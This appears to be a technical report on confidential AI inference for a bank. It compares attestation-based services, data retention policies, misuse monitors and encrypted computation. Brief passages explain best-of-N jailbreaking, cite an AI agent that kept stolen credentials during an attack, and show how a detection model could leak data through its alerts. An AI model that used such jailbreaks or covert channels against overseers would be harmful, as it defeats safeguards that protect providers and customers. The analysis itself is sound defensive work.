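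Cohere plans to publish its whole serving stack as open source so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak data. The release will help only if the build is reproducible. Publishing the stack is easier for Cohere than it would be for OpenAI, because Cohere has already released the weights of several models for research and has fewer secrets in its serving code.

Cohere also has not said how often verification happens. If it happens only when a machine starts, the bank could improve on this by asking for a fresh report on every connection. Single tenancy makes this fairly easy, since the bank would have few machines to check and could investigate any new one.

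### Open models behind one verifier

Several smaller companies run models whose weights anyone can download, such as OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper. These services have no weights to hide, so they only need to protect the customer's data. A customer can also download the same model and calculate its hash, which is impossible with a secret model.

Phala, whose engineers measured the slowdown on B300s, sells access to such models on its own machines and through six other services, including Tinfoil and Privatemode. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a common format for the evidence. The customer's software can send a nonce and check the attestation before sending any data, and each response comes with a signed receipt. Requests go through Phala's gateway, so the customer gets one attestation report for the gateway and a reference to an attested session with the service behind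 it. The customer has to trust the gateway's software as well as the software that runs the model.

Phala advertises that developers can keep their existing code for OpenAI's interface, change only the web address, and save the receipt number when they need proof. Ordinary client software doesn't check an attestation, so a bank that changed only the address would send its loan files before looking at the evidence, if it looked at all. A receipt can help an auditor reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't prevent files from being sent to the wrong machine.

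The signatures also depend on the chips underneath. The applications that passed attestation with TEE.fail's forged reports used Phala's own toolkit, dstack.

Phala's page shows traffic of 648,000 tokens a day in November 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs requests to competing AI services. The eight-GPU server that ran MiniMax in Khan and colleagues' benchmark could generate that many tokens in a little over four minutes. Phala also has customers who don't come through OpenRouter, so its total traffic is larger, but the figure suggests that few OpenRouter users were choosing a model for this kind of protection.

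### What the large clouds and Anthropic offer

Microsoft rents out confidential VMs with H100s, and Google Cloud offers the combination of TDX and an H100 that Wang and colleagues tested. A customer can load a model with downloadable weights onto such a machine, compile its own copy of the serving software and check the attestation whenever it likes. The bank can resolve most of its questions better this way than with any finished service. But it has to do the engineering, and it can't use a model whose owner won't share the weights.

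Microsoft also began previewing a finished service in September 2024, starting with Whisper. Whisper's weights were already public, so the preview tested the protection of customers' recordings but not the harder case where the model must also be kept secret.

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines with no permanent storage and no direct network access. Amazon built them for work on the main processor, which suits encryption keys and small models better than large ones. Amazon also designs the security hardware and signs the attestation, so an enclave customer relies on the host's own signature, whereas a customer on an AMD machine in Microsoft's cloud can check one from AMD. Amazon's signature may be enough if the bank is worried about a dishonest employee, but it offers little protection against Amazon as a company.

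Anthropic and Pattern Labs have published a design for confidential inference, but *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a different scheme called EFS. 凤凰网 reports that EFS stores data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys, and that automated monitoring sends its findings directly to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and traffic.

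EFS would complement confidential inference, because EFS controls what happens to data after a request and confidential inference protects it during the request. A bank could block access to the archive by withdrawing its key, but its next prompt would still be readable on the machine running Claude, because the model has to work on readable text. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Anthropic is likely building a confidential service as well.

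### The services side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The last row describes a machine that the bank rents and sets up for itself.

| Service | Models | Whom it aims to lock out | Who checks attestation, and when | Is the serving code public? | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Private Inference (pilot) | No published list | OpenAI's own staff | Not disclosed | No release announced | No published results |
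| Cohere Model Vault | Cohere's | Cohere and the cloud provider | Comparison with values registered at Intel; frequency unclear | Release planned | Audits possible once the code is out |
| Phala | Models with downloadable weights | The host and the service's operator | Customer's software, if the customer sets it up; a receipt for each response | Partly | TEE.fail defeated the attestation of applications built with its toolkit |
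| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Models for Apple's devices | Apple's staff | User's device, before sending a request | Some source code, and every production image | Open to researchers, with a bounty |
| Google Private AI Compute | Gemini | Google's staff | User's device, on connecting | No | Audit by NCC Group |
| Meta Private Processing | Models for WhatsApp features | Meta's staff | WhatsApp on the user's phone, on connecting | Partly | Audits by NCC Group and Trail of Bits |
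| Rented confidential VM with a GPU | Any model the bank can copy | The host's administrators | The bank, as often as it likes | The bank can choose open software | Laboratory attacks on the chips |

The consumer systems have the best record of outside testing, but a bank can't send them its loan files in bulk. The bank can check the most about business services whose models are the least secret. OpenAI's pilot matters because it would add a leading closed model to the business services, but so far outsiders know less about it than about any other service.

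### Secret models in the customer's own data centre

The bank could also keep its files in its own data centre and run the model there. The provider sends encrypted weights, which the bank stores on its own disks and a confidential VM decrypts. Because the bank is then the host, the TEE mainly protects the provider.

*Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the data storage company VAST Data has launched DataEnclave, a product that supports this arrangement. NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers supplies the mechanism for releasing the model key, and the provider controls the key broker. Red Hat and the Tinfoil project are developing open-source software with the same aim of running a proprietary model on highly sensitive data without exposing either.

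This placement has a large advantage for the bank, which controls the network. The bank can let the loader fetch the key, close the outgoing connection, and only then send in the loan files. A malicious loader could still copy every prompt, but it could not send the copies out. Before reopening the connection, the bank would shut down the confidential VM and wipe its memory and disks. The confidentiality of the files then depends on a firewall that the bank's own staff run, so the bank no longer needs to read the provider's code to know that no prompts have left.

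The provider is in a much worse position than it would be in a cloud. The bank's technicians can open the server at any time and attempt an attack such as TEE.fail. A list of approved processors doesn't help, because the bank has one of them and could extract its key. It could then use that key to sign a report for an ordinary computer and receive the key to the weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit network link can copy in about 13 minutes. The provider couldn't get the copied model back, though it could refuse to send the next one.

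A provider can reduce the risk by putting the servers in a locked cage with its own cameras, or by sending only models whose loss would do it little harm. It also has to decide how often the servers must contact it. If the confidential VM must renew its key every day, the provider can cut off a machine after someone publishes a new attack, but the bank has to keep reopening a connection it would rather leave closed.

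Some customers don't allow any connection to outside networks. In 2025, Google began offering Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud on hardware at customers' own sites, including sites cut off from the internet. It advertised support for confidential processors and GPUs. A remote key broker can't reach a disconnected site, so the key has to arrive some other way, and the provider can't withdraw it remotely afterwards.

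## Promises not to keep data, and the need to detect misuse

Until services such as OpenAI's Private Inference leave the pilot stage, a bank that wants to use a leading closed model has to rely mainly on a contract to protect its loan files. The contract can forbid the provider to train on the files, limit who may read them and set a deadline for deleting them. The bank can sue if the provider breaks these terms, but it first has to detect the breach.

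In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. In 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR), the strictest retention term on offer, on its most capable models because it wanted to search the logs for attacks.

### What zero data retention covers

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI does not keep an eligible customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing the request. OpenAI also promises that its staff can't review this content and that it doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. A provider could honor those last two promises and still store every loan file for a month.

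The law creates one exception by requiring US companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its filters flag, even for ZDR customers, and its staff review them. Anthropic words its exceptions more broadly. Its ZDR agreements still let it store prompts and answers where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that label requests as harmful or harmless, so a record that one of the bank's requests looked like fraud could remain after the text itself is gone.

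Coverage also varies by product. Anthropic's agreements apply to its API and to tools that use a company's API key, but not to beta products. OpenAI's agreements cover eligible business and API customers, so an employee who pastes a borrower's letter into a personal ChatGPT account isn't covered. Some features require storage. If the bank submits a batch of files overnight and collects the answers in the morning, the provider has to store the data in the meantime.

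The same model can come with different terms from different sellers. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models on Bedrock, its model marketplace, for up to 30 days, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Eligible customers have to request full zero data retention (ZDR).

Zero data retention (ZDR) takes effect only after a request is finished, so it doesn't stop an intruder or a dishonest administrator from copying the text from memory while the model and safety classifiers are using it. But it greatly reduces how much a thief could take. If a bank sends 10,000 loan files a night and the provider keeps them for 30 days, the provider holds about 300,000 files at any time. Under ZDR, a thief would have to be inside the system while the files were being processed.

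### The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence and feared that users would delete the relevant ones. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but on 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. A district judge upheld the order in June over OpenAI's objection.

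According to OpenAI's public statement on the case, the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu plan for universities, or API customers who used ZDR. OpenAI therefore had to keep the deleted chats of a small firm on the Team plan, even though the firm might have considered itself a business customer.

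ZDR customers were exempt from the order because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI did store Enterprise customers' conversations, but the court left those customers out of the order. For a bank worried about litigation between its provider and a third party, ZDR is therefore safer than a promise of prompt deletion.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. In January 2026 the district judge upheld a further order requiring the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed.

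A court could also try to make a provider start logging ZDR traffic. If a bank had only a contract, and no attestation to reveal that the software had changed, it would depend on the provider to tell it about the logging, and a court can forbid the provider from doing so.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic introduced its rule on 9 June 2026 alongside two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos is open only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers such models. Companies with ZDR could continue to use older models on their existing terms, but had to turn retention on to use the new ones.

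Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In one, called best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect that someone has already tried 299 times.

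OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes the same problem in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned break-in.

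Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against about 50 organizations that Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. An attacker may also be using a customer's stolen login, in which case the customer has as much reason as the provider to want the traffic monitored.

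These examples give a provider good reason to keep some information between requests, but they don't show that it has to keep the full text or that 30 days is the right period. Anthropic would need to show how many attacks it catches by keeping prompts for a month that it would miss if it kept them for less time or stored only a risk score.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't open retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

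These controls didn't address many regulated companies' objection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports companies telling it that letting another firm store sensitive data may require them to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and audit the new arrangement. Rules may also limit who can see legally privileged papers, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers, unlike the companies' own staff, don't have clearance to read this material.

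CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes further and says that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That claim is too strong, because the GDPR lets a company use an outside processor under suitable terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says, more plausibly, that such retention is awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

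The rule also made a customer's settings more important. On Bedrock, companies had to allow data sharing to use Fable 5 in June. Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had enabled sharing for a whole account to restore the zero-retention default, because sharing stayed on after the models were withdrawn.

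The models have since returned, and AWS now says it stores the retained data itself and doesn't share it with model providers. A bank can also set its account to zero retention, and AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock then blocks any request to a model that requires logs. But the setting applies to one geographical region at a time, so the bank has to repeat it in every region its staff can use.

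### From the August preview to the position in December

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. A company has little to gain by taking that risk just to look good, so this is some evidence that Anthropic believed its argument, though not that the argument is right.

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while OpenAI keeps its zero data retention (ZDR) promise. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, names Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers.

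On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the logs into the customer's own cloud account. It consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Eight members of a financial industry security group worked on the design. The group's head, Scott DePasquale, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that they defined who holds the data and keys, what the automated review can see, and when a person may look. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic would give eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, which ended the June rule for them after less than three months.

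Some large companies remained wary. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), published on 14 September, relays a report based on people familiar with the matter. According to that report, NVIDIA was limiting Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and using its own for internal work. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, wanted an irrevocable ZDR guarantee before it would offer Anthropic's models in its products. None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters. The report doesn't give a start date for the restrictions, so the companies may have imposed them in response to the June rule and not yet lifted them.

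Palantir's demand points to a weakness in the interim arrangement. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic reserves the right to change or withdraw the arrangement. It now includes Fable 5.2, released in November, but covers only customers' internal business applications and some products whose makers have agreed separate terms with Anthropic. The bank could use it to review loan files, but perhaps not to run a chatbot for borrowers. AWS says the arrangement will end on 31 December 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, after which AWS will keep all traffic to those models for up to 30 days.

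EFS became available in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported the release on 23 November, and Pogorelec describes it as a public beta. It works with Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's service is still to come. Companies with neither EFS nor interim ZDR are still subject to the 30-day rule.

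The availability of OpenAI's system is less clear. OpenAI had planned to start releasing it in September, and 凤凰网 reported in late November that the company's product page listed it as half of the Private Intelligence package. The listing shows that OpenAI is offering the system, but not how many customers can use it.

### How the two monitors work

With all of Anthropic's options turned on, EFS would handle the bank's traffic as follows:

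1. The bank sends a loan file and Claude answers. Safety classifiers check this exchange by itself, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
2. The service writes the prompt and the answer to the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted under the bank's key. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copy after the transfer.
3. An automated monitor reads a rolling window of this stored traffic. It looks for serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
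4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers.
5. The bank's security staff collect the report, look up the conversations in their own logs and decide what to do.

Software can't search for attack patterns in ordinary ciphertext, so the bank has to let the monitor decrypt the logs with the bank's key. The bank can end that access because it controls the key.

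On Bedrock and on Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitor instead of Anthropic, and the data stays within the cloud company's systems. The bank avoids adding another data vendor if it already uses that cloud, but it has to trust the cloud company's monitor.

Storage in the customer's account, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. If a bank turned on only the first, its logs would move to its own account, but the provider's staff might still review them.

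OpenAI's system similarly keeps the logs on infrastructure that the customer controls and uses automated software to read related interactions together. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the logs itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The two systems differ more after an alert, when OpenAI receives the category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the underlying text if it wants to appeal.

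| | OpenAI Private Safety Processing | Anthropic EFS, with all options on |
|---|---|---|
| Where the logs are | Customer's infrastructure; a version with storage at OpenAI is in development | Customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What the monitor reads | Prompts and answers from related interactions | Prompts and answers in a rolling window |
| What the provider's staff receive | Category and severity of an alert | No prompts or answers; the announcement doesn't specify what else |
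| Who investigates | Customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer |
| Status in early December 2026 | On OpenAI's product page; extent of release unclear | Public beta |

Anthropic overstated the case when it described EFS as giving "complete privacy", the same as ZDR. Nobody holds the prompts afterwards under ZDR, whereas EFS leaves the bank with an archive that a thief could steal or a court could demand, and that software the bank didn't write reads regularly. The bank may still prefer this to an archive at Anthropic.

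Sending alerts to the customer works well when the culprit is an intruder with a stolen password or an agent that has exceeded its instructions, but badly when it is the customer. A front company set up to develop malware would receive its own Safety Cases and ignore them. The provider needs some signal of its own to detect this kind of misuse, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's version.

But that signal creates a problem for honest customers. Suppose the bank's fraud team asks a model how criminals split transfers to avoid detection. OpenAI might see only a severe alert in a category such as fraud and suspend the account. To clear itself, the bank might have to hand over the conversations it wanted to keep private.

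### What a customer cannot yet check

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should learn where the company stores it, for how long, and what the company does with it. Both companies answer the first question fairly well. The other two are harder to answer because monitoring for misuse creates new data about what customers send.

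Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Rereading a 30-day archive every day would mean processing each prompt about 30 times, so a practical monitor might store summaries or risk scores instead. A summary such as "asked about tax fraud by a dentist in a small village" could be as sensitive as the prompt. Neither company explains in its announcement whether its monitor makes such records, where it keeps them or when it deletes them.

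The announcements also do not explain how the monitors connect activity across customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to catch attackers who spread their work over several accounts. If those accounts belong to ten companies, each with its own storage and keys, no single archive contains the whole pattern. A system that detects the pattern has to combine information from all ten, so it holds data derived from each company's prompts.

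Gogia thinks the approach is feasible, since security products have long worked from derived signals, but expects it to be hard to verify. In August, The Next Web pointed out that outsiders had no way to check OpenAI's central claim that software traces patterns while no employee reads the text. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* had already linked in June to a technical white paper on the security of the data Anthropic retains. The bank should ask for both papers, and for one that covers the EFS monitor.

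### Would a monitor inside a TEE resolve the conflict?

Neither announcement mentions attestation. If the monitor ran in a TEE, the bank could release the log key only to an approved version of the monitor, as a model provider does with the key to its weights. The claim that no employee can read the text would then depend on the chip and the approved code instead of the provider's word alone.

If the provider worries that publishing the detection rules would help attackers avoid them, it could deliver the detection model as an encrypted file of numbers, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic do with secret weights. The bank would then examine only the public program that runs the model and controls what leaves the TEE.

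Suppose the program releases only alerts, each with one of 16 categories and one of four severities. There are 64 possible alerts, so each carries at most 6 bits. A malicious detection model could encode data in its alerts, but a limit of ten alerts a day would restrict it to 60 bits a day, or fewer than eight letters of ordinary text. The timing of the alerts could carry a little more unless the program sent them on a fixed schedule.

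A TEE could also help detect attacks that span several companies. Ten customers could each release their logs to one attested monitor, which would compare the logs without showing any customer the others' data. The customers would first have to agree on what the monitor could output, as two banks would before pooling transactions. Putting ten companies' prompts behind one set of hardware protections would also make that machine a more valuable target for an attack like TEE.fail.

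This would settle much of the argument over privacy, but not what should happen after an alert. Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the open problems with such designs. If an AI agent broke into another company's network, investigators would want to know what it had done and who had instructed it, which they could not learn from six bits. Someone would have to decide in advance who could order the release of the full record. The bank would want that power itself, while the victim might want a court or the provider to have it.

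The monitor also needs logs, so a trusted execution environment can't restore zero data retention in its strict sense. It can only make the logs harder to misuse. A company whose rules forbid any archive would still have to choose a model that doesn't require one.

### A dispute over a customer's research

Customers also worry that a provider might learn from their work. Reuters reported that OpenAI had come under scrutiny over claims that it may have trained models on user data to help solve a mathematical problem. The dispute concerned a mathematician's data in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train on customers' data unless companies opt in, although both collect anonymized metadata to improve their products.

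That position doesn't resolve an individual case. Consumer and business accounts have different settings, so the type of account matters. An outsider would also need to see what went into the training data and who had opened the conversations, and OpenAI holds both records. A resemblance between two proofs would be weak evidence by itself, because mathematicians working on the same problem often try the same methods.

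Zero data retention (ZDR) gives a provider less to misuse, but a suspicious customer still has to trust that the provider deleted the data. An access log would help only if the customer or an independent auditor received it, and a log of human readers would not show whether a program had copied the text into a training set. Confidential inference with software that the customer can examine would give better evidence. A mathematician could check beforehand that the program kept no readable copy. The main remaining question would then be whether two people had reached the same result independently.

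## Cryptographic alternatives: computing on data that stays encrypted or split

Two cryptographic methods can keep the bank's loan files unreadable outside its own computers, so the bank would not have to trust a chipmaker or a provider's promise. With homomorphic encryption, the provider calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer. With secure multiparty computation (MPC), the bank splits each number into random shares, and two or more computers calculate on the shares without receiving the number itself. Both methods have become much faster since 2025, but for large language models they are still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

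### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Most recent homomorphic systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which works with approximate decimal numbers. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, give its encryption formula, and a version with small numbers is easy to check by hand. Let the secret key s be 7, and keep only the last six digits of every result, adding 1,000,000 if it is negative. To encrypt a message m, the bank picks a random number a and a small random error e, then sends a and b, where

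b = m + e − a × s.

The bank decrypts by calculating a × s + b, which gives m + e.

The inputs 3 and 4 and the weights 2 and −1 from the start of the report should give 2. The bank first multiplies its inputs by 100 so that a small error changes only the decimals.

| | Message | Error | a | b | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 300 | 2 | 412,609 | 112,039 | 302 |
| Second input | 400 | −1 | 735,214 | 853,901 | 399 |
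| 2 × first − second | 200 | 5 | 90,004 | 370,177 | 205 |

The provider can calculate the last row without the key, because it only applies the weights to the a and b columns. The bank then calculates 90,004 × 7 + 370,177 = 1,000,205, keeps the last six digits, and divides by 100 to get 2.05. The errors make the answer slightly wrong, but without them, anyone who knew one of the messages could solve the equation for the key, s. Real systems replace these single numbers with polynomials that have 65,536 coefficients, so nobody can guess the key.

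Multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder. The hidden values multiply to 302 × 399 = 120,498 instead of the exact 120,000. The error grows from 2 to 498 because each input's error is multiplied by the other input. The product also contains s², so the provider needs an extra key from the bank to turn the result back into an ordinary pair.

The scale has also grown, from 100 to 100 × 100. To restore it, the provider divides everything by 100, which leaves about 1,205, which represents 12.05. But this also reduces the space for each number from six digits to four. Multiplying 1,205 by 302 would give 363,910, which doesn't fit in four digits.

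A ciphertext can therefore go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row. The settings in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) allow 13. After that, the server has to restore the lost space through bootstrapping. It runs an approximation of the decryption formula using an encrypted copy of the bank's key, which produces a new ciphertext of the same number. Bootstrapping adds a little error in CKKS, whereas some other schemes use it to reduce the error.

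Kanpak and Unat measured one bootstrap at 368 milliseconds on an H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

### Arithmetic on split numbers

In MPC, the two servers might belong to the bank and the model provider, as in *SecureRouter* (2026), or to two outside companies. Suppose they have to multiply the bank's input, 7, by the provider's secret weight, 5. All arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 107 becomes 7. The bank can therefore split 7 into 61 and 46, which add up to 107, and give one share to each server. Either share alone could come from any number from 0 to 99.

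To add two hidden numbers, each server adds its own shares. To multiply them, the servers need a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers and their product, prepared in advance and split in the same way.

| | Server 1's share | Server 2's share | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 61 | 46 | 7 |
| Weight y | 82 | 23 | 5 |
| Random number p | 30 | 74 | 4 |
| Random number q | 55 | 48 | 3 |
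| Product r = p × q | 71 | 41 | 12 |

The multiplication then goes as follows:

1. Each server subtracts its share of p from its share of x and sends the other server the result. Together they learn that x − p = 3. In the same way they learn that y − q = 2. Neither server knows p or q, so these differences reveal nothing about x or y.
2. Since x = p + 3 and y = q + 2, the product xy equals r + 2p + 3q + 6.
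3. Server 1 calculates 71 + 2×30 + 3×55 + 6 = 302 and keeps 02. Server 2 leaves out the 6 and calculates 41 + 2×74 + 3×48 = 333, keeping 33.
4. The new shares add up to 35, the correct product.

The servers must never reuse a triple. If they used the same p for two inputs, the difference between the two messages would equal the difference between the inputs. A language model needs billions of multiplications, but larger versions of the triple let systems handle whole matrices at once.

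### Why language models strain both methods

Matrix products use only addition and multiplication, so both methods can handle them. But a transformer, the design behind most language models, also normalizes its values, passes them through curved activation functions, and uses softmax to turn scores into proportions. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12%. CKKS can't calculate exponentials or divide by an encrypted number.

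Designers therefore replace these functions with polynomials. A simple one for e^x is 1 + x + x²/2. At x = 0.5 it gives 1.625, close to the true 1.649, but at x = 4 it gives 13 instead of 54.6. A longer polynomial stays accurate over a wider range but needs more multiplications and therefore more bootstrapping. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose system Themis runs Llama 3 on encrypted prompts, explain that because a few values inside a language model are unusually large, the polynomial applied to every value must cover a wide range.

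Park and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the scores by four, which brings them into a range where a short polynomial approximates the exponential well. They then square the result twice, since (e^(x/4))⁴ = e^x. They also put fixed tokens in front of the prompt and rotate the model's internal coordinates, which lowers the largest values.

The designers choose each range by running sample texts, so an unusual document could produce scores outside it. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports that two earlier systems failed on 8-billion-parameter models because some scores fell outside their fixed ranges. The bank should test any such system on its own loan files, which may be very different from the samples.

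MPC handles these functions better because the servers can compare hidden numbers and look up values in tables. But many of these steps require the servers to exchange messages and wait for each reply. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, cites a 2022 system that spent more than 85% of its time on these functions. Newer protocols spend a smaller share of their time on them. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) cuts the share from 56% to 42% for BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters that classifies text. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) cites a system combining both methods that spends over 75% of its time on matrix products when the parties are far apart.

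Memory is another obstacle for homomorphic encryption. Llama 3's weights took up 112 terabytes in the form CKKS requires, until Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to just under one terabyte.

### The fastest results

In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) processed a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 in 21.6 seconds. They cite 20 seconds for Sylph, a hand-tuned system from Park's group, on the same type of hardware. The table compares published results for models that generate text, and "Prompt" in it means the time until the first output token is ready.

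| Source | Method | Model and text | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s for the prompt |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 8 B200 | 43 s for the prompt |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 s for the prompt |
| Park and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens, only the last 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s for the prompt, 33 s per output token |
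| *ROSETTA* | Homomorphic | Three models up to Llama-3-8B, 512 to about 8,000 tokens | Type not given | 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per output token |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic, including the choice of each token | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 | 4,630 s for the prompt, 544 s per output token |
| Ma and colleagues | MPC with two servers | GPT-2, 128 tokens | 2 RTX PRO 6000 | 1.07 s for one pass through the model |

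Jayashankar and colleagues' Llama prompt took 241 seconds on one B200 GPU with encryption, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it took without. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) also put the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude in their review of homomorphic systems for language models. Well-configured confidential inference loses only a few percent of its speed.

A prompt of 128 tokens is about 100 words, much shorter than a loan file. Even at that length, an eight-GPU server taking 21.6 seconds per prompt would need 60 hours to produce one token of each answer for 10,000 prompts. At the speed Park and colleagues estimated, a 100-token answer would take 55 minutes. They timed one of the model's 32 layers and multiplied. Their split between public and private text could still suit the bank, which could send its standard instructions unencrypted and encrypt only the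 borrower's details.

Kanpak and Unat's times are longer partly because their server also chooses each token. The choice stays encrypted, so the server has to process the whole vocabulary every time. In most other systems, the customer's computer decrypts the scores, picks a token and sends it back encrypted, so the customer's computer has to stay online until the answer is complete. Kanpak and Unat found that moving this step to the customer's computer would save their server only 2.2% of its time.

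MPC is faster for small models but moves a lot of data. In Ma and colleagues' test, one BERT-base classification of 128 tokens took 1.15 seconds, and each server sent 0.89 gigabytes. Both GPUs were in the same system, and the researchers projected about 10 seconds for servers connected over a long distance. Each classification also used up 13.7 gigabytes of random data prepared in advance, so 10,000 classifications would need 137 terabytes. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *From Models to Services* (2026) cites about five minutes per token with three servers.

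When a system works within its ranges, the loss of accuracy is usually small. In 13 tests by Ma and colleagues, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Jayashankar and colleagues' encrypted BERT-base scored 69.3% on a reasoning test, the same as the ordinary model. But Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the systems they reviewed ran an unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted, so the bank should ask whether a published speed applies to the model it wants to use.

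### Where the speed is already good enough

Running small text-classification models on encrypted data is feasible. *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) ran BERT-base on a consumer graphics card in an average of 7.04 seconds per input by processing 256 inputs together. At that rate, three cards could sort 10,000 short letters in about six and a half hours. A credit score that only requires multiplying a few facts by fixed weights is even easier to compute, because it needs no bootstrapping.

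Jayashankar and colleagues suggest money-laundering checks, genetic risk predictions and searches through legal documents, where a delay of tens of seconds matters less than secrecy. These proposals rest on laboratory timings, not reports from working services. The bank also can't add this protection to an existing service by itself because, as *From Models to Services* points out, the provider has to run the protocol. None of the commercial services compared earlier does so.

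### What the two methods assume

Homomorphic encryption, unlike attestation, doesn't require the bank to read the provider's code, because software that saved every prompt would save only ciphertext. The provider still learns the length of the prompt and the number of tokens in the answer.

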